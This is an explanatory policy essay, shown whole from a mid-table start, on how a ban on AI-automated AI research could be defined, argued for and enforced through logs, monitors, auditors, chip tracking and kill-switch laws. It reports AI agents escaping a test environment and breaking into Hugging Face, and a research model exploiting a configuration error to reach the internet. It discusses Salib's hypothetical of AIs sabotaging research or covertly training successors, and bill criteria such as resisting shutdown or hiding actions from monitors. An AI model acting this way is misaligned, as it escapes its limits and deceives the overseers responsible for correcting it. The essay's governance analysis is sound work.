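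| Model grades its successor's answers | Forbidden | Depends on what a step is | Could use up the whole limit | Unknown until after training | Probably forbidden at frontier scale |
| Model writes training data | Forbidden | Depends on what a step is | Could use up the whole limit | Unknown until after training | Forbidden at frontier scale |
| AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training | Forbidden if training code counts | Depends on what a step is | Adds to AI's share | Allowed | Probably allowed |
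| Model finds safety flaws in another | Forbidden once the developer trains on them | Allowed if a person chooses the fixes | Adds to AI's share | Usually allowed | Probably allowed |
| Retailer adapts a small model | Forbidden | Allowed if a person checks the data and starts the training | Adds to AI's share | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Closed loop | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless people do enough other work | Forbidden, but only after a large gain | Forbidden |
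| Closed loop with a manager who approves everything | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on whether approving counts as work | Forbidden, but only after a large gain | Forbidden |

The rule about the kind of system is the hardest to evade if it covers training code, but it then applies to almost everyone who trains a model. The rule about human decisions exempts most ordinary work but is the easiest to satisfy on paper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak, non-autonomous improvement loops are arguably already running. A rule aimed only at full autonomy would miss these loops because people take part in them. The share and gain rules both depend on numbers that developers would calculate about themselves, and developers would have an incentive to choose the most flattering method.

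Legislators could combine two definitions, using computing power to decide which developers the law applies to and human decisions to set what those developers must do. Students, retailers and Karpathy would then be exempt. A frontier developer could let its agents run small experiments but would need a person who understands the results to approve every large training run. Agents could still find a powerful new method in small experiments, but the developer couldn't use it for a frontier model without that person's approval. Large runs are few and expensive, so a person could realistically review each one carefully, but not read 700 experiments. This would still allow a lot of automated research, so anyone who wants to stop AI from speeding up research at all would find it too weak.

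### Precise thresholds or a rough start

In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one participant doubted that any precise definition would work: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. Lawyers tend to worry instead that a definition will be too vague.

The argument began in 2024, when the blogger tsvibt asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* how a government could ban research aimed at AI more capable than humanity. He wondered whether a fuzzy definition would be a problem, since the law uses them all the time. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, answered in September 2025 in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. She argued that society can tolerate a court that confuses murder with manslaughter, but not a mistake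 that ends civilisation. She thought a ban on "AI that could cause extinction" would be useless, because nobody could prove a violation until it was too late. She also argued that companies would exploit any vagueness, as multinationals do when they legally avoid most of their taxes, and that an AI ban companies had "80% avoided" would be unacceptable.

Her model is nuclear arms control, which defines specific precursors: any nuclear test explosion, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. She wants equally clear thresholds for AI, with strict liability, so that a company would be liable even if it meant no harm and took care. If specialists don't supply the thresholds, she expects officials to choose whatever is easiest to measure, probably computing power, and companies to design around it.

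Hernandez is right that a ban has to apply before the harm, which makes automated AI research a better target than extinction. But the nuclear comparison is too optimistic. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures as yardsticks, not as limits on what a country may own, and the missile figures come from voluntary export guidelines. These figures are useful because physics connects them to a bomb, but no such connection exists between a 10% gain, or a 25% share of research, and an intelligence explosion. Her own examples of AI precursors, which she offers only as illustrations, include systematic deception and the ability to replicate autonomously, both much harder to measure than plutonium.

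A precise law can also miss its purpose. One commenter brought up the former US ban on assault weapons, and Hernandez replied that it at least listed specific models, features and magazine sizes, so courts could apply it. Another commenter thought that many of those features concerned how military a gun looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A limit of 10^23 FLOP could likewise be easy to enforce but still allow the experiments that matter.

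The best reply to Hernandez is that a regulator can start with a rough definition and improve it. One commenter suggested a deliberately broad rule that officials would narrow as they learned which systems are safe. Waiting for a precise definition is also risky, because AI keeps improving and the companies that oppose a ban may gain influence. American insider-trading law also started with a broad rule. Congress banned deceptive practices in general terms in 1934, and regulators and courts spent decades working out which trades the ban covers.

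A lawyer in Tokyo offered Japan's tax authority as another example. It deliberately keeps some of its rules vague and penalises companies that follow the text of the law but violate its spirit. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, so honest firms know roughly where they stand, but it doesn't consider itself bound by an answer that someone exploits in bad faith. An AI regulator could similarly announce that accepting suggested code is fine, that an agent working overnight needs a written plan, and that approving 700 experiments without reading them doesn't count as approval. Hernandez found the example useful but doubted that it would work in Europe without strict liability. She also worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules, though precise laws carry the same risk.

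The harsher the penalty, the more precise the definition needs to be. A licensing agency can correct a bad rule within months, and a company that guesses wrong may lose some time. Insider traders can go to prison under a definition that courts developed case by case, but prosecutors have to prove that the violation was wilful. The Sanders and Casar bill carries a penalty of up to 20 years in prison and covers reckless violations too. Under a rough definition, an engineer could commit a serious crime by misjudging how much help from a coding agent the law allows.

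## The argument for banning this one activity

A precise definition is worth the trouble only if legislators have a good reason to single out automated research. The supporters' case has five premises:

1. AI systems that do AI research can make AI progress much faster.
2. Progress that fast would outrun safety work and human oversight.
3. The resulting harm could be irreversible.
4. A ban on automated research would remove most of the speed-up.
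5. Such a ban would cost less than halting AI development.

The first three are reasons to slow AI progress by some means, and they support a cap on computing power equally well. Only the last two are reasons to ban automated research in particular. Someone can therefore accept every warning about an intelligence explosion and still reject the ban.

### How much faster AI could make progress

In the simplest models of an intelligence explosion, a better AI system improves its successor faster. If A stands for capability, the model is

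rate of improvement = k × A^p

where k is a constant and p measures how strongly better AI speeds up further research. If p is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the explosion fizzles. Above 1, each doubling takes less time, and on paper capability becomes infinite by a definite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, in which AI researchers speed up the computers they run on. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

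Hardly anyone expects this literally, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it is even harder to achieve than the equation implies. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design, train and test each new system. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it never falls below a month, at most twelve generations fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements add up to a finite one, however big each is, though growth could still be faster than exponential. For capability to become infinite, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Halving it every time would be enough, but cutting it to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original length would not, because those times add up without limit.

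Ord thinks generation times will probably stop shrinking at some point. He finds it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over the work, settle into a steady but very fast exponential, and then level off near some limit, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. But the argument for a ban doesn't depend on infinite growth. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

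Whether real AI research would keep speeding itself up depends on r, Chan and colleagues' measure of the balance between a growing AI workforce and ideas that get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed there and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

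In the calculation, r is λ/β, where λ is how strongly research output responds to more researchers and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With those values, each doubling in the quality of AI software takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and after nine doublings, or 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

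The λ of 1.40 looks too high. It means that twice as many researchers would produce 2.6 times as much, but in the standard theory that Ord describes, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Setting λ to 1 without changing r lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is still short. A lower r would matter much more. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

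The supply of chips could also limit AI progress once human labor no longer does. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. It might if AI agents can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has the data to settle the question.

For now, the gains from using AI to improve AI are probably too small to sustain themselves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that engineers report, they roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it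 has been rising. AI can still help with research below the 15% threshold, but progress would slow down again if companies stopped adding people and chips.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Nobody can confirm such a forecast from today's measurements because, as Ord shows, whether growth explodes depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of capability, and small differences near the threshold lead to very different outcomes.

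There is fairly good evidence that AI can speed up research several times over, since AI has probably caused most of the recent speed-up at one company while people still make the main decisions. The evidence for an intelligence explosion is much weaker. Without an explosion, the case for a ban holds only if a speed-up of several times is itself dangerous.

### Whether AI systems would refuse

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that an AI would improve itself even if it could. He argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. People who worry about AI risk usually assume instead that a capable AI would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

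A builder can't be sure what goals a new system will have, even if the builder is an AI. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they later gave it more keys than chests, it went on collecting keys it didn't need. It had learned to value the keys, which had only gone along with the reward. An AI that trained a successor on its own reward could likewise produce one with different goals, and the stronger successor might then compete with it for resources. Rewriting its own weights wouldn't remove this risk, because the new version might not keep the old one's goals.

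Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: seeing this danger, improving themselves, and making a successor share their goals. He argues that seeing the danger is easiest, since most people can do it, while only a few can advance AI research and nobody has worked out how to make an AI share their goals. He therefore expects AI systems to recognise the danger before they can improve themselves, and to hold back until they can do so safely. He predicts progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

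Today's research agents have little say over what they work on. When a researcher at OpenAI tells an agent to fix a training program, it can do so without wanting a better successor to exist. If it refused, the company could retrain it or use another model. Models have also understood the danger for a long time. Salib himself found that GPT-4 could explain it. That understanding has evidently not been enough to stop them, since agents now do a good deal of AI research.

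Salib partly allows for this. He sets aside tool-like systems that people use to improve AI and that don't understand their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. Current agents are far more general than the tools he had in mind, but people still supply their purpose. He also accepts that people could push AI past human ability themselves, for example by running millions of copies of a human-level system that work together. The leading companies plan to do something close to this.

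Salib's argument could matter more for future agents with lasting goals of their own. Such an agent might refuse to do AI research, which would slow progress. It might also pretend to help while adding bugs, or secretly train its successor to share its goals. Salib thinks AI systems might sabotage human research to prevent stronger rivals, and he sees a benefit in that. But such sabotage should alarm a developer that relies on those systems to build and test its next model. His argument is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that people could supervise automated research, though only a weak reason to expect slower progress.

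If legislators banned only AI that improves itself "on its own", they would forbid what Salib thinks AI systems will avoid anyway, and would still allow companies to instruct AI systems to do research that improves AI, as companies already do.

### Whether safety work could keep up

Some defences can't move as fast as the threats they are meant to stop. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. Laws, safety standards and public debate are slow for similar reasons.

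Faster progress also means bigger jumps between models. If a company released a model every six months and research ran at ten times today's pace, each release would bring five years of progress at the current pace. Ord worries that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrived. As the company's staff did less of the research, they would also lose the opportunity to notice faults and the expertise to fix them.

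Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automated research are already getting harder to measure. One well-known METR measure is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, but the longest tasks in the test take a person about 16 hours, so it can't distinguish between models that can handle longer ones. A regulator who wanted to act at a certain level of ability might not know when a model had reached it.

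AI can also help the defenders. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in cybersecurity, where both are mostly digital. AI systems may also speed up safety research, and they may far exceed people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before they do so in general, which would give society more time. These are good reasons to doubt that every danger would develop faster than its remedy, but they offer little reassurance about the slowest remedies, such as legislation and vaccination.

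The argument for banning only automated research also holds only if society can cope with the pace of human-led progress but not with the pace of AI-led progress. If society already can't cope with human-led progress, banning AI's help isn't enough, and MIRI's proposal to stop most advances makes more sense. If society could cope with three times the current pace, a strict ban isn't needed yet. Nobody has measured the fastest pace society can cope with.

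### What 25 researchers thought

Researchers who work on these systems tend to share the worry about speed, but many don't favour a ban. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

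Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Sixteen had technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. A fair number must therefore have thought automated research dangerous while doubting that it would lead to explosive growth.

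Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's coding tools to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some company researchers said academics hadn't seen how fast progress had been inside the companies, and sceptics said companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Both explanations for the disagreement are plausible, and neither shows who is right. Later evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic supports the company researchers' view of how useful AI would become, but it doesn't show that agents can come up with new ideas, which many of the 25 thought would be the hardest part to automate.

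The researchers disagreed about red lines. One thought a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Another expected verifying companies' compliance to be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. A former employee of a frontier company described a red line as a very stupid supervisor but the most trustworthy kind, because a crude rule is at least clear. Almost all the researchers favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much research a company has automated, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits.

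Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random. They found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts, and researchers who take the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept an invitation. That 20 of the 25 were worried is therefore good evidence that many informed people are, but not that four-fifths of AI researchers are. The interviews also count somewhat against a ban, because even in this worried group, many preferred monitoring automated research closely to forbidding it.

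### Whether the harm could be undone

People can usually recover from a dangerous product by withdrawing it, but they might not be able to withdraw an AI system that had escaped. Chan and colleagues describe capable agents that act against human interests, keep running outside their developer's computers and form networks that are hard to contain. They think this could, at worst, lead to human extinction. Recursive self-improvement adds another danger, because one system with bad goals could pass them on to every later system. A developer that noticed the fault several generations later might have no trustworthy model to go back to, and no staff who remembered how to build one without AI.

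The political harm could also be lasting. Existing checks on power work because no government or company can vastly outthink the rest. If one of them got far enough ahead, it could disable its rivals' defences or take control of a state with much less human help than a coup needs today. Ord adds that faster research widens the gap between a leader and a competitor only a few months behind. At ten times the current pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

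None of this has happened. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their test environment, but the incident didn't lead to a lasting loss of control. Progress could level off before AI became powerful enough to cause the worst outcomes, and technology could spread quickly enough to stop a leader from dominating everyone else. But the premise is only that the harm *could* be irreversible, which is easy to accept. How much it supports a ban depends on how likely the harm is, and neither the growth models nor the interviews provide a probability.

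Supporters often add that a government can lift a mistaken ban, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. But if a ban delayed a cure for a disease by five years, lifting it wouldn't bring back the people who died in those years. The main difference is scale, because permanent loss of control would harm everyone alive and every later generation. Even a fairly small chance of it could therefore outweigh a large but temporary loss.

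### How much of the speed-up a ban would remove

A simple formula shows how a limit on AI's share of the work would affect the pace of research. Suppose that AI does a share *f* of the work at *s* times human speed, and people do the rest at their normal pace. The speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The first part of the denominator is the time people still need, and the second is the time AI needs. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

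| AI's share of the work (f) | AI works 10 times as fast as people | AI works 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

If AI does half of the work, research speeds up by less than a factor of 2, however fast the AI is. A 50% cap would cut a speed-up of 3.6 to 1.8, and a complete ban would cut it to 1. The cap would also break the feedback loop, since a better AI could no longer make research much faster.

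At the other end of the table, a company that kept people in charge of just 5% of the work would comply with a rule against fully closed loops, and its research could still go about seven times as fast. A rule that requires only human approval might therefore remove very little of the speed-up. This premise holds for a strict limit on AI's share of the work, but not for many of the rules that campaigners and legislators have proposed.

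The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another, but in a real company, agents can work on one project while people work on the next. The human part then sets the pace, and the speed-up rises to 2 with a 50% AI share and to 5 with an 80% share. The cap still limits the pace to double, and it prevents more of the speed-up than it did when tasks were sequential. The formula also assumes a fixed mix of tasks. If agents could run a thousand cheap experiments in place of one that a person had carefully chosen, progress might depend much less on human judgement. Regulators would then have to count the additional experiments as AI work, because a cap based only on the original tasks would leave them out.

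A shortage of computing power would change the result in the other direction. Suppose that experiments take up 40% of the time and run no faster when an AI designs them. Even if agents working at ten times human speed did everything else, research would be only 2.2 times as fast. Capping their share at 50% would lower that to 1.8 times, a small reduction for such an intrusive rule. If computing power is the main bottleneck, automated research is less dangerous and banning it is less useful.

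Burtsev's simulations lead to a similar conclusion about feedback. He chose settings in which AI takes 24 years to reach general competence and another 72 to reach superintelligence if it contributes nothing to research. With weak feedback, those periods shrink to about 21 and 53 years, and with much stronger feedback, to about eight years and less than three. He picked the numbers to show how the mechanism works, not to predict dates. Still, if feedback is strong, a ban could turn a sudden transition into one that takes decades, and if it is weak, a ban would delay general competence by only a few years.

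### What a ban would cost

A ban on automated research would leave much more of the industry running than a halt would. Companies could still sell their models, and people could still build better ones. Progress would slow, whereas a halt would stop it. If METR's tentative estimates for Anthropic are right, the company would progress at about 60% of its current pace without AI's help, so five years of progress at today's rate would take a little over eight years.

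The lost progress could still be valuable. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring new medical cures and other technologies years or decades sooner, and a ban would give up much of that. The size of the loss depends on what automated research would improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad abilities the wider economy needs. If AI systems mostly improved at the narrow ones, the public would lose little from a ban, but many of the dangers would also be smaller.

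The argument that a ban would do less harm than a halt applies only to a ban on *using* AI for AI research. A ban on possessing any model able to do it, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, could be worse for customers than a halt that left existing models alone. The bill's supporters therefore can't rely on this argument.

Requiring every company to stop training new models might be safer in one respect than banning only the use of AI to improve AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed controls to slow research at every company except a favoured one. Officials would have many chances to do that if they had to judge how much AI help each company was using. They would have fewer under a halt, because a large training run would break the rule whether people or AI designed it.

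## How a ban could be checked and enforced

A halt to frontier training would also be easier to check than a ban on automated research. A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors know what kind of building to look for. Automated research uses the same buildings and chips, but it looks like any other use of a finished model. An agent fixing a bank's payment software and an agent fixing a training program both read and write text, and inspectors could tell them apart only by the content of that text.

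Measuring a developer's total computing power would not show whether it was using AI to improve AI. Suppose a law let each developer use 10^23 FLOP a year for AI-driven research. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips can do about 10^20 FLOP per second, so it could use up the year's allowance in 17 minutes. That is about 1/30,000 of the centre's annual capacity, far too little to notice from outside. A regulator would have to know what individual jobs were for, and usually only the developer knows that.

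### Records of computing power and agents' work

Developers already record which jobs run on their chips. A law could make them sort those jobs by purpose, such as serving customers, training a model or running agents for staff, and report the totals to a regulator. The regulator would then notice if internal use suddenly doubled. OpenAI evidently keeps such records, since it can say how many dollars' worth of agents its median researcher uses per day.

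The totals wouldn't show whether people or agents chose the experiments. The developer would also write the labels, and many jobs fit more than one. An experiment that tests whether a model behaves safely may also show how to train a better one.

OpenAI has built something close to the register of research jobs that a regulator would want. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, including agents' work during training and evaluation. The company built it to stop dangerous jobs, but an official with access could also use it to see which jobs are running.

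Logs of agents' work are the most direct way to check what the agents worked on and how people supervised them. A full log contains the instructions an agent received, the files it changed and the commands it ran. An inspector could see whether the agent worked on a training program or a payroll system, who approved the work and how many hours passed before a person looked at it.

Nobody could read all these logs, so an AI would have to read most of them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), an account of the company's new safeguards, describes how this can work. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the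 work it monitors.

OpenAI's monitors look for break-ins, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. A regulator could have similar monitors look for work on training code. That work may be easier to detect, because an agent that a researcher has told to improve a training program has no reason to hide it. But the company runs the monitors, and it might have a reason to hide the work.

Logs also help only if they cover everything and someone acts on them. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI did not monitor all the training runs and other jobs in which its models used tools. In November 2026, California sued the company over the break-in. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left their test environment, and that it learned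 of the attack from Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. But if a company can overlook hundreds of agents attacking another company, a regulator shouldn't assume that the company's records of less conspicuous work are complete.

Logs would not reveal every use of AI in AI research. A researcher may discuss an idea with a chatbot, think about it over the weekend and write the code by hand. A ban could reasonably ignore such cases, because a person still does the slow work of thinking and coding.

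### Auditors and whistleblowers

A frontier developer's logs contain its most valuable secrets, so companies will resist sending them to a government office. Khanna proposes having auditors work inside the company instead. According to Stan, the agency they report to would also set standards for test environments and kill switches, and regulate the advanced chips that developers use. The summary's criminal penalty for disabling logging is important because auditors can't do much if logs are missing.

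An auditor inside the company could examine unreleased models, read research plans and ask staff about who made particular decisions. METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of this approach. It produced a useful estimate of the speed-up, but only a tentative estimate of how much AI contributed to it. METR also needed Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic could redact its findings. An auditor with legal powers would not face those restrictions, but would find AI's contribution just as hard to measure. Auditors could probably establish that a company relies heavily on research agents, but they could not reliably tell a company at 24% from one at 26%, as a 25% cap would require.

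A bipartisan bill in Congress takes a lighter approach. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, license outside organisations to audit frontier developers for critical safety incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Violations would cost $1 million each, and some in the industry object to what they call an "aggressive auditing regime". These auditors would be little use for enforcing a ban unless Congress changed what they look for, because an AI agent can find a cheaper way to train a model without causing a safety incident.

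Employees can report things that wouldn't show up in logs or audits, such as a manager telling a team to keep a project out of the official records. To do so, they need protection from being fired or sued. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which became law in September 2025, protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. But automated research is legal today, so employees who see it have no violation to report. A ban would give them one, which may be among its more useful effects.

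Whistleblowing also depends on witnesses. A secret project with 500 researchers has 500 people who might talk. If AI agents did nearly all the work, ten people might be enough, and the company could choose the ten most loyal. Whistleblowers are therefore least likely to expose a closed loop, the arrangement that most worries supporters of a ban, so enforcement would have to rely more on auditors and logs to detect one.

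### Chips and international inspection

Without a treaty, none of these tools would reach companies in other countries. MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the fullest account of how international inspection might work. Intelligence agencies and police would start by looking for existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from insiders. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

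Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities that would house any large group of chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant devices to go on the chips, which would allow finer control and fewer visits. Scher and colleagues reject a system based on voluntary declarations, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

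Tracking shows where the chips are and who owns them. Monitoring is supposed to show what they are doing, and inspectors would first check whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. That check would help much more with enforcing a cap on training than with enforcing a ban on automated research, because research agents are existing models. An inspector who found 50,000 chips running an approved model might have found a customer-service business or the world's largest AI laboratory.

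Scher and colleagues argue that the world should stop before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI development, because after that a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which they expected to be more invasive. A year later, AI probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so the problem they hoped to avoid has arguably arrived. Any treaty drafted now would need to put something like the logs and auditors described above inside the monitored facilities.

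To help check its ban on research, the draft would allow only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs it still permits. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in one of these runs, they would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research, even if they never found the laboratory. They would also interview researchers, which the draft considers practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

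Inspectors can treat a new method as evidence of a violation under the MIRI draft because the draft bans research by people and AI alike. A ban on automated research alone would leave people freer, but a new method would not show a violation, since a person might have thought of it. Inspectors would lose their best physical evidence, and would have to ask for the experiments and notes behind the method and judge whether the account was believable.

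Chip tracking also becomes less effective over time, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a single chip could do more than 16 can do now. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case. A ban on automated research would slow the fall in required computing power, but human researchers would continue to find better methods.

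Inspection can reveal a secret project, but it can't stop a government that openly leaves the agreement. In that case, the draft relies on diplomatic pressure, export controls and sanctions, and ultimately on countries acting to disrupt the project. Governments have accepted intrusive inspections for nuclear material, but only after long negotiations, and there is little sign that similar negotiations on AI have begun. In September President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

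### What existing law reaches

Many AI laws apply when a company "deploys" a system, so they cover automated research only if internal use counts as deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release in most of the texts, and that a few definitions explicitly included internal use.

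This finding is encouraging for regulators, but it depends on particular legal interpretations, and a company with good lawyers would argue for others. For instance, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate would fine anyone at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting its requirements. It is unclear whether an agent that only edits its developer's own code would count as deployed "in commerce".

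Reading "deployment" broadly, to include internal use, would also achieve less than it seems to. If a law requires a safety report before deployment, the company would have to write the report earlier, but it could then automate its research.

Legislators have passed several relevant laws since that review. OpenAI (2026) says it has to prepare for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The California law defines deployment as making a model available to others, but separately requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries. New York has also passed a frontier AI law. These rules require developers to assess, report or manage risks, but none of them forbids automated AI research. Chan and colleagues found the reporting rules inadequate for research use.

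They also apply only to models above certain sizes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company will comply, says it depends on legal thresholds for computing power, unlike OpenAI's own safety policy. A regulator can use these thresholds to determine which models the law covers, but not what those models are doing.

Older laws can apply to a company's internal use of AI once that use harms someone. California's complaint against OpenAI concerns models that the company was testing in-house, and it relies on state rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances, neither of which was written for AI. The state is asking for a court order requiring safeguards. It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), so a regulator that plans to rely on a company's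 cooperation may not get it.

The federal government has stretched an older law further. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, says that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking skills. Officials can evidently stop a model when they are worried enough. But export and nuisance laws would be a poor basis for a ban on automated research, because such research usually harms nobody at the time and need not involve a foreign customer.

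The law already restricts what companies can do inside their own laboratories with dangerous materials such as anthrax, even if they don't sell them. Stix and colleagues also reviewed the rules for dangerous germs and toxins, new chemicals and pesticides, and repeatedly found limits on internal access and use.

### Powers to stop a breach

ControlAI and Khanna would both require developers to obtain a licence. Withdrawing that licence is the quickest remedy once a regulator has found a violation, and an agency can usually do it without proving a crime. Withdrawal works well against a company that has customers to lose, provided the licence covers internal work. If the licence covers only sales, the company could stop selling the model and keep using it for research.

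ControlAI also wants regulators to be able to delete a system. This would take away the main benefit of breaking the rule, but officials would have to confirm that no copy of the weights survived, which would be hard. The staff would also remember any better training method the agents had found, and with enough chips they could use it to build a similar model.

Criminal penalties target individuals, who can't treat a prison sentence as a business expense. They require a precisely defined offense, which Khanna's penalties for disabling logs and safeguards nearly have. Turning off a log is a specific act that a jury can understand without an opinion on recursive self-improvement.

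The most detailed emergency powers are in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. PolicyRisk's page on the bill lists it as in committee. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to do any of these things.

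The developer would have to obey the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or some other forensic review. The developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If five days passed without an answer, the request would fail, and the developer could go to a federal appeals court.

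The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for breaking the law and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower fine could exceed the smallest companies' daily revenue from it. The higher fine could reach $7.3 billion a year. A very rich company that thought it was a few months from superintelligence might pay that, which is a reason to have criminal penalties as well.

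The bill has a gap as a way to enforce a ban, because its "covered incidents" do not include automated research. They include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, accessing its own weights without permission or pursuing a goal nobody intended. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. An agent that helps to build its successor as instructed does none of these things. Congress could fix this by adding violations of the ban to the list.

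Internal use raises two more difficulties. The bill applies only to companies that offer the technology to others, so a developer that kept all its models to itself would be exempt. OpenAI would be covered because it sells its models, but it could dispute whether the law applies to a model it hasn't released. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test, so OpenAI might claim this exemption for an incident that the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill. The claim would be weak, since the agents had left the test environment, and Congress could rule it out by adding a sentence to the bill.

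### What OpenAI has been able to stop

A shutdown order only works if the developer can carry it out. The best public evidence that one could is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. OpenAI had also stopped some work in the summer, after the Hugging Face break-in. These two interruptions in three months show that a leading developer can temporarily halt frontier training.

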